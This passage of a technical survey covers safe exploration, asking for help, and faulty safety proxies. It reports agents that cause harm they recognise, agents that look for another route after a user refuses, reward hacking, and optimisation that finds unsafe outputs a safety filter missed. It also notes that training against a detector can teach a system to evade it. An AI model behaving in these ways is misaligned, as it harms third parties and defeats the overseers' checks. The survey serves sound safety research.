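4. Take that action if the mentor chose the same one in a recorded situation close enough to this one. Otherwise ask the mentor, do what the mentor does and record it.

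The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check in the fourth step limits the loss from each mistake to L times the permitted distance. If n numbers describe a situation, then over T rounds the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and n = 1, ignoring constants, the regret is 0.01 and the learner asks 100,000 questions. For n = 10, the regret is 0.52 and the learner asks 720,000 questions, so it needs help in 72% of rounds.

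The learner does not need to know L, which is an advantage over SafeOpt and LoSBO. But the regret bound is proportional to L, so a designer who doesn't know L can't work out how safe a run of a given length will be. The theorem guarantees only that the extra risk disappears as runs get longer and the algorithm's settings are adjusted for the length.

The local generalization assumption can't simply be dropped. If every action other than the mentor's were certain to cause a catastrophe, the learner would have to avoid all mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for some classes with finite VC dimension.

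### Mistakes that change everything afterwards

This model compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. If the learner has driven onto ice where the mentor would crash too, the mentor's product falls along with the learner's, so the learner incurs no regret for getting there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) corrects a flaw in some earlier definitions of regret by letting the mentor and the learner start in the same state and follow separate paths. The paper illustrates the flaw with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. The earlier definitions count a learner that ends up in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. The paper's definition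 adds 1 to that learner's regret in every later round.

Their main step is to show that a learner good enough at avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. They split the regret into two parts: the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the learner is in. To bound the first part, they choose payoffs that describe the chance of ending up in particular states. If the learner's total payoff is at most R below the mentor's under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, it earns at most (T + 1) · R less reward than the mentor over T steps.

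R shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This holds with infinitely many states, no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states, where a learner could eventually ask for help in every state. But the rates are slow here too. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 3% of the highest possible reward for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Records of safe behaviour could reduce the number of questions, but this algorithm learns only by asking.

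The learner also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would need different decisions, even though a measure based on size alone would rate them as nearly the same. A better measure would place them far apart, but someone has to find it, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

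### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor. The learner already has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the learner sees the reward only if it commits.

An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward changes at a rate of at most L, which the learner knows. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

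Under these assumptions, Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. If every input lies at distance T, committing might earn 1 each time or lose LT − 1, and the learner can find out which only by trying. One trial could lose about as much as the whole run could earn, but never trying could forgo a total reward of T. The learner is stuck for much the same reason as one whose safe set can't expand.

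For less extreme inputs, the algorithm abstains whenever the distance is greater than about ln T. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes and commits there by default. For example, if the observed average reward in a cube is −0.5 and the allowances for noise and for differences within the cube add up to 0.4, the true average reward of committing there is below zero with high probability, so the algorithm abstains in that cube from then on.

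This reverses the rule for a certified set, because inside the radius the learner may commit until the evidence shows that committing is harmful. With a million rounds and L = 1, the radius is 13.8 and a single commitment can lose at most about 14. That is small compared with the million the run might earn, but if such a loss counted as a violation, the algorithm would offer no protection against it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable for every T, since any fixed loss can be made up if the run is long enough.

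The regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

which grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs. The second term is the price of abstaining far from the origin. But for n = 1 and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, while a learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 million. At a billion rounds the term is about 430 million, and the bound starts to be useful.

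### Do AI agents stop and ask?

A language model that works with software tools can abstain by ending the task. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving someone access to a house when it isn't clear who is meant. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The gain was 0.40 when the instructions required them to quit if they needed more information or couldn't rule out negative consequences. Under those instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

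Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, but it was already low (1.05 out of 3 for Claude 4 Sonnet), and the tasks were selected for their risks. Frequent quitting could therefore reduce helpfulness much more in routine work.

Asking a useful question is harder than quitting. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential details hidden or made confusing. The agent could get a detail from a simulated human by asking about it specifically. With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask, it solved 39% and asked about 61% of the hidden or confusing details. GPT-5.4 solved 86% with the details supplied and 17% when it had to ask. None of the four models tested solved more than 10% of the programming tasks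 when it had to ask.

When Opus 4.6 couldn't explore the database first, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. An agent may therefore not realize it needs help until it has started, which is dangerous if the early steps can't be undone. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the gaps were missing facts rather than hazards. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for good questions, and it became better at both asking questions and solving the tasks.

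Agents seem to do better when the risky action is easy to recognise. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 0.98 for confirming financial actions on a computer and 0.99 for confirming high-risk ones. *SEAM* (2026) tests a less obvious case, in which neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful, but together they show that the final, irreversible step would hurt a third party. A careful assistant would check before taking that step, but according to the paper's subtitle, agents recognise the harm and cause it anyway.

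In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller to choose between asking, searching, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. They copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, ran every available option and recorded whether the task succeeded, what it cost and whether the agent did something irreversible without authorisation. The controller raised a small model's overall score by up to 0.0575. This kind of training needs an environment that can be copied, because the agent has to take the irreversible actions to find out what they lead to.

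### When the mentor is wrong or too late

Every guarantee based on a mentor is relative to that mentor's performance. If the mentor has a 0.1% risk per round, a learner with zero regret still has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if there is no such mentor.

People who approve the actions of AI agents fall far short of that standard. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file that has an ordinary name but that it filled with raw invoice data several steps earlier. People approved 55% of the unsafe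 requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24% when they saw a display that traced where the data came from and stated the combined effect.

Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The better display reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with a plain log of the same facts, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Even at an unsafe approval rate of 24%, a reviewer would refuse all of ten independent unsafe requests only about 6% of the time.

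Asking users too often can make their answers worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. Asking fewer questions helps if the agent can act freely only where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a restricted environment, or sandbox, cut the prompts in its coding tool by 84%. This works only if someone has set the sandbox's boundary correctly. A user's refusal may not stop the agent either, since agents tend to look for another way to reach the same goal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

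The theory also assumes that the answer arrives before the learner has to act. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down because a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong. A car at 10 metres per second travels 8 metres in that time. Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. In Pong, the decisive error often happens hundreds of frames before the point is lost, so a human who steps in just before the loss can't prevent it.

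The cart on the track shows that the longer an answer takes, the earlier the cart must ask. At speed 4 it can still stop from position 14, but only by braking at once. If it keeps its speed for one step while it waits for an answer, it reaches position 18 and can no longer stay on the track. It would have to ask by position 10, and each further step of waiting makes that deadline 4 units earlier on the track.

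A learner that waits for help still needs a fallback action, and sometimes none is safe. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining never does harm, which is true of a dial at 0 but not of a car that stops in fast traffic. In one version of the method Saunders and colleagues used, the Blocker never blocks the action it rates least dangerous, so the learner always has a move, even when every action is catastrophic. GoSafe and SOOPER avoid such situations by switching to a backup policy while it can still keep the system safe. A learner with a slow mentor could similarly enter only states where it can wait safely.

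## When the proxy for danger is wrong

Suppose the sensor on the dial reports a margin of 8 − x at setting x, while the true margin is 6 − x. With L = 2, the learner reads 8 at setting 0 and certifies the settings up to 4. At 4 it reads 4 and moves to 6, and at 6 it reads 2 and moves to 7. It continues to 7.5, 7.75 and so on towards 8. It records no violations because all its readings are positive, but every setting it uses after 6 violates the true constraint.

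The smoothness bound is correct here and the readings contain no noise. The guarantee holds for the function the sensor measures, which is the wrong function. The records also look good because the learner earns nearly 8 per round, while the best safe setting earns only 6.

A sensor that reported 4 − x would be wrong by the same amount in the other direction. The learner would stop at 4 and make false-unsafe errors between 4 and 6. It would lose 2 units of money per round but cause no damage.

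A constraint compares the signal with a fixed number, so a constant error like this changes which actions pass. The same error in a reward would do no harm, because a learner that believed every setting earned 2 more than it does would still choose the same setting. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where an error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally doesn't affect which response scores highest.

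### Raising the threshold

Let ĝ(x) be the reported margin, and suppose someone knows that it is never more than e too high. If the learner uses only settings where ĝ(x) ≥ e, then

g(x) ≥ ĝ(x) − e ≥ 0,

so all these settings are safe. On the dial, e is 2. Requiring a reading of at least 2 means that 8 − x ≥ 2, which stops the learner at 6, exactly at the true limit.

This precaution causes a large loss if the sensor is better than the designer fears. The learner would stop at 4 with a correct sensor, but at 2 with the sensor that reads 4 − x, losing 4 units per round.

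The bound e has to hold at every setting the learner might use, and a small average error on past data doesn't establish that. Suppose another sensor is correct up to setting 5 and then sticks at 1. If the operator never went above 5, the past data would contain no errors. The learner would read 1 at every setting from 5 up, so it would keep raising the setting in steps of half a unit to 10, where the true margin is −4.

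Learned signals can also look much better on the data used to tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a language model that graded other programs' output agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on the 15 directories used for tuning, but in 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories.

A designer without a worst-case bound can use a statistical one. To limit AI agents to a token budget, *Green SARC* (2026) admits an action only if its predicted token use plus a margin fits the budget. It calculates the margin from past prediction errors, using the same conformal method as Feldman and colleagues' alarm, so the chance that a new action exceeds the budget is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, 1,000 admitted actions could still include ten breaches on average. As with the alarm, the bound no longer applies once behaviour changes, for example if the agent learns to favour actions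 whose token use is underestimated.

An allowance for sampling error doesn't correct errors in the proxy itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a confidence allowance to the average harm score of a language model's responses, but a learned model assigns those scores. If that model misses a kind of harm, scoring more responses only narrows the interval around the wrong average.

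### Why optimisation finds the errors

A false-safe error matters only if the learner has a reason to take the action it wrongly considers safe. The highest rewards are often near the safety limit, where even a small overestimate of safety can make a violation look safe.

Methods that use a log barrier are especially sensitive to margin errors near the limit, because the barrier's push away from the limit is proportional to 1 divided by the margin. At setting 5.9, the true margin is 0.1 but the wrong sensor reads 2.1, so the push is 1/21 of what it should be. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this makes margin errors more serious as a policy approaches the limit.

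Optimisation also tends to select actions whose danger the learner has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true danger of 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 3.5 on average. A learner that picks the action with the lowest estimate will therefore underestimate its danger by about 1.5 on average, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

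Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the learned cost estimates of two standard algorithms with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were consistently too low. They attribute many of the violations during training to this underestimation, because it made dangerous actions with high rewards appear safe.

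Raising all the cost estimates didn't reliably reduce violations. When Gao and colleagues added a constant to the cost, violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. Neither constant came from a bound on the error, and a constant raises the cost of safe and dangerous states alike. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds a cost only to states that resemble them. It substantially reduced violations in simulation while earning similar rewards. But it relies on accurate costs from the environment, and the learner has to visit unsafe states before it can store them.

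The same selection effect can defeat a safety filter. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that generates N responses, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest learned reward. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

In one toy problem, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The learned reward is much noisier for the unsafe 1%, so it is sometimes far too high for them. The share of returned responses that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, even though the filter is no less accurate. Choosing among the accepted candidates at random, instead of by learned reward, keeps the share near 2.3%.

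The mathematics is simple in the worst case. If a share ε of all candidates is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe candidate, the system returns one of them with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

For ε = 0.01, this probability is 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. Even when the average errors of the filter and the reward are very small, a long enough search will still find the rare cases where both are wrong.

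Wachi and colleagues then tested a language model on 714 adversarial prompts, with up to 256 responses to each. With one reward model, the share of unsafe responses rose from 9.1% to 13.4% as the number of candidates grew. With another, it fell to 6.8%, although the candidates and the filter were the same. More optimisation therefore raises the share of unsafe responses only if the reward tends to favour those that the filter missed. The experiment used a second classifier to decide what was unsafe, which is also a proxy.

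Training a system against a detector carries a similar risk, because the system can learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour.

### Where the error comes from

A signal can measure the wrong quantity. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated traffic system in which a few self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's journey. The cars are rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely and the average speed rises, while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

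If a hazard is missing from the signal, even real violations may not correct the learner. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost budget of 0. Reward and cost are both 0 for the safe action and both 1 for the unsafe one. The cost model was never trained on the dangerous event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The learner takes the unsafe action, observes a real violation and increases the weight on cost. But that weight multiplies a predicted cost of 0, so increasing it never changes the learner's choice.

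Designers who write the cost by hand can also leave hazards out. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), the cost penalises a simulated cleaner for hiding dirt and for picking it up without delivering it. Both are known ways to cheat, and a cost written for them might not penalise others.

Other signals measure something relevant but use a poor threshold. According to *Investigating the Significant Individual Historical Factors of Driving Risk*, Wang and colleagues counted a near-crash when a car slowed by at least 1.5 metres per second squared. The paper itself uses 0.4, and also counts cars that follow another by less than 0.6 seconds or brake with high pressure. A learner trained to avoid near-crashes would have to avoid quite different events under these two definitions.

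Harm can also occur after the feedback is given. People usually rate an AI adviser at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on its advice. *RLHS* (2025) finds that these ratings often misrepresent how useful the advice was, and that training on them can encourage deceptive or inaccurate answers. It proposes simulating the likely consequences and showing them to evaluators before they rate the advice. This helps only to the extent that the simulation predicts the consequences accurately.

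Finally, the people or programs that supply the ratings may make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small, fast language-model judges repeat over 85% of the errors that other decision models make most confidently. A second judge of this kind would rarely expose such an error.

A faulty signal can also make a planner too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compares several faults in a simulated planner that has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving its workspace. With noisy distances, or a margin network trained on only half of the workspace, the planner stopped short of the goal because it treated safe areas as unsafe. The more dangerous fault occurred when the distances were exact but the planner's model of motion had the wrong speed. The planner then reached the goal but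 broke the constraints in three of five runs, and a test of the distance signal alone would not have revealed the fault.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

For decades, road safety researchers have used near misses as a substitute for crashes, because it can take years to observe enough crashes on a local road. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) cite two tests for such a substitute in *From Lagging to Leading*. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and places or drivers with more of one should also have more of the other.

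They applied the second test to hard braking, which they measured through Android Auto, Google's software for using a phone in a car. They compared braking rates with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. In a single month, 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had crashes. After they controlled for road type, lanes, ramps and curves, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states.

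The relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California, with coefficients on the logarithm of the braking rate of 0.23 and 0.02. If this is the natural logarithm, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy, but with so many segments even a very weak association can be statistically significant. The Virginia result is useful evidence, but the California result suggests that hard braking adds little information there once the type of road is known. A threshold chosen in one state may also be wrong in the other.

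A lack of near misses can also mislead. Segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with the lowest positive rates, because many had too little traffic to produce a recorded event. A learner that treated a rate of zero as the safest would therefore select the roads with the least data.

The number of near misses per crash also varies between studies. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from a study of 100 instrumented cars, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes from a larger American study, or about 1.6 per crash. The larger study counted any contact with an object as a crash, and also counted cases where a single tyre left the road, so part of the difference may come from how crashes were defined. But a designer who used the first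 ratio to estimate crashes from the second study's near-crashes would underestimate them by a factor of seven.

A proxy for danger can also be measured inaccurately. A common measure at junctions is the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. *HERMES* (2026) cites evidence that automatic estimates of this time are less reliable than values calculated from the vehicles' true paths. Traffic offences are another common proxy for crashes. *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences* (Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues, 2016) combined 144 results from 99 studies, and noted that nobody had previously combined such results or established how far measurement error inflates the link between offences and crashes.

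All this evidence comes from people who were not trying to minimise the proxy. Hard braking often prevents crashes. A learner penalised for every hard stop might become safer by leaving more room, or it might brake too gently when a child runs into the road. It would make few hard stops in both cases, so a designer can't use the correlation among human drivers to predict which will happen.

### Planning for the worst constraint

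*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write that reward for the training environment, then avoids states where these possible rewards differ widely.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in a building without stairs. The reward penalizes wet floors but not stairs, because the robot doesn't need a stair penalty there. In a new building with stairs, a robot that took the reward literally would treat them as harmless. With inverse reward design, the penalty for stairs is unknown, so a cautious robot avoids them.

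The caution is essential for the same reason that the driver on ice couldn't rely on a best guess about the brakes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) infers the true reward from several rewards written for different environments. It then plans with the average of the possible rewards, and acknowledges that this ignores uncertainty. If the limit on the dial were equally likely to be 6 or 8, a learner that averaged the two margins would go to 7, which is over the limit if the limit is 6.

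Inverse reward design relies on assumptions about where the error came from, but it doesn't require the size of the error to be known. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. The set of candidate rewards must also include the true one. If nobody included stairs as a feature, for example, the robot can't be uncertain about them.

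In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) replace the assumption about the designer with one about correlation. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation r with the proxy in the situations a known reference policy visits, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. In situations the reference policy never visits, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. In the situations it does visit, the worst-case problem reduces to maximising the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

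### Limits on departure from known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the definition of a correlated proxy that this work uses. They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r,

where both gains are relative to the known policy and in standard deviations, and χ² measures how differently the new policy distributes its time over situations and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the old one.

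The idea was tested in five simulated environments. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. The "limited" column shows results with a penalty on χ².

| Environment | Known policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, limited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
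| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The proxy was correlated with the true reward in all five environments, but optimising it without a limit always did worse than keeping the known policy. Optimising it with the limit did better than the known policy. However, the table reports only the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy couldn't choose the strength that way.

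The limit also has to apply to the situations a policy reaches. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the known one at each decision took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In this task, penalising differences from the known policy at each decision did not improve on it.

These results concern rewards, and the theory behind them doesn't carry over to constraints. The wrong sensor on the dial reads 8 − x, which has a correlation of 1 with the true margin. With r = 1, the term for departure disappears from the bound, so the formula places no limit on where the learner can go. That would be fine for a reward, because the sensor ranks every position correctly. A safety constraint needs a bound on the sensor's error, in the units of the margin.

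Wachi and colleagues do treat a constraint. If a share κ of the responses that pass the filter is unsafe, and the final policy differs from random choice among them by χ², the share of unsafe responses it returns is at most

κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)).

For κ = 0.01 and χ² = 1, the bound is about 11%. It doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows, but even a policy that doesn't depart at all returns unsafe responses 1% of the time. The designer also needs to know κ, which requires some way to recognise the filter's mistakes.

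Known behaviour may itself be unsafe. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) therefore adjusts how far a policy may move from a baseline policy during training. The algorithm starts with a small distance and increases it whenever the cost rises or the reward falls, then moves the policy back towards the set that meets the cost limit. On five control tasks, it had a tenth as many violations as earlier methods on average and earned 40% more reward. It could leave an unsafe baseline only because the cost signal was correct, so it doesn't help when that signal is wrong.

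### Several independent signals

A second sensor helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Four sensors on the same part of the casing might all read 8 − x at dial setting x, and the learner would still go to 8. If a fifth sensor measured the stress inside the machine and read 6 − x, a learner that always used the lowest reading would stop at 6. This rule is safe if, at every setting, at least one signal is not too high. But any single signal that reads too low will hold the learner back.

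Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, and even a hundred are worth less than 2. In their test with real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone, because judges without that error could give the same scores if the true quality were different. To detect one, someone has to compare the scores with an outside source, such as a program that checks the answers.

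On a set of mathematics problems, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overrated their choices less. Neither the more elaborate ways of combining the scores nor using the lowest score was clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers. An attempt to certify how far the panel could be wrong failed for lack of data. With 80 pairs of checked answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate it applied to was only 0.017. A useful certificate would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

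### Audits against the true outcome

An audit compares the signal with the real outcome in a small share of cases. It needs no prior assumption about the size of the error, but someone must be able to observe the true outcome. The audit must also continue as the learner's policy changes, because labels from old data alone could not correct errors in places that only the new policy visits. Li and colleagues, who introduced the dead zone for learned costs, label a small number of the current policy's runs during training and use them to update the cost model.

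*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also corrects a proxy with feedback. It proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired reward never leads to a lower true reward than a reference policy achieves. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it doesn't rule out constraint violations, because the reference policy may itself violate the constraint.

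Auditing the learner's own actions reveals violations only after they happen. If someone checks one round in a hundred at random, a learner that has settled at 7.9 will use that setting for 100 rounds on average before anyone notices. An auditor also needs 299 random checks without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rounds are violations, and about 3,000 to conclude that fewer than 0.1% are.

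Certifying an average cost can be even harder. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects safe behaviour from recorded data and tries to certify the selection from a checked sample. With samples of 200, it certified that the average cost was within budget on only one task, and in only 5% to 8% of attempts on that task. It never issued a false certificate, but it usually gave no answer.

On the dial, audits can begin before the learner takes any risk, because the sensor is already wrong at setting 0. A technician with a trustworthy instrument would measure a margin of 6 there and see that the sensor reads 2 too high. To use this at other settings, the learner needs a bound on how fast the error can change. Suppose it changes by at most 0.1 per unit. The true margin at x is then at least

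(8 − x) − 2 − 0.1x = 6 − 1.1x,

so every setting up to 5.45 is safe. A second audit at 5.45 would extend this to 5.95. Two expensive measurements and a cheap, faulty sensor are enough to bring the learner almost to the limit without a violation.

The method now relies on the bound on the error, just as the margin relied on L, and safe readings can't confirm either one. For example, the sensor that sticks at 1 would pass every audit up to setting 5.
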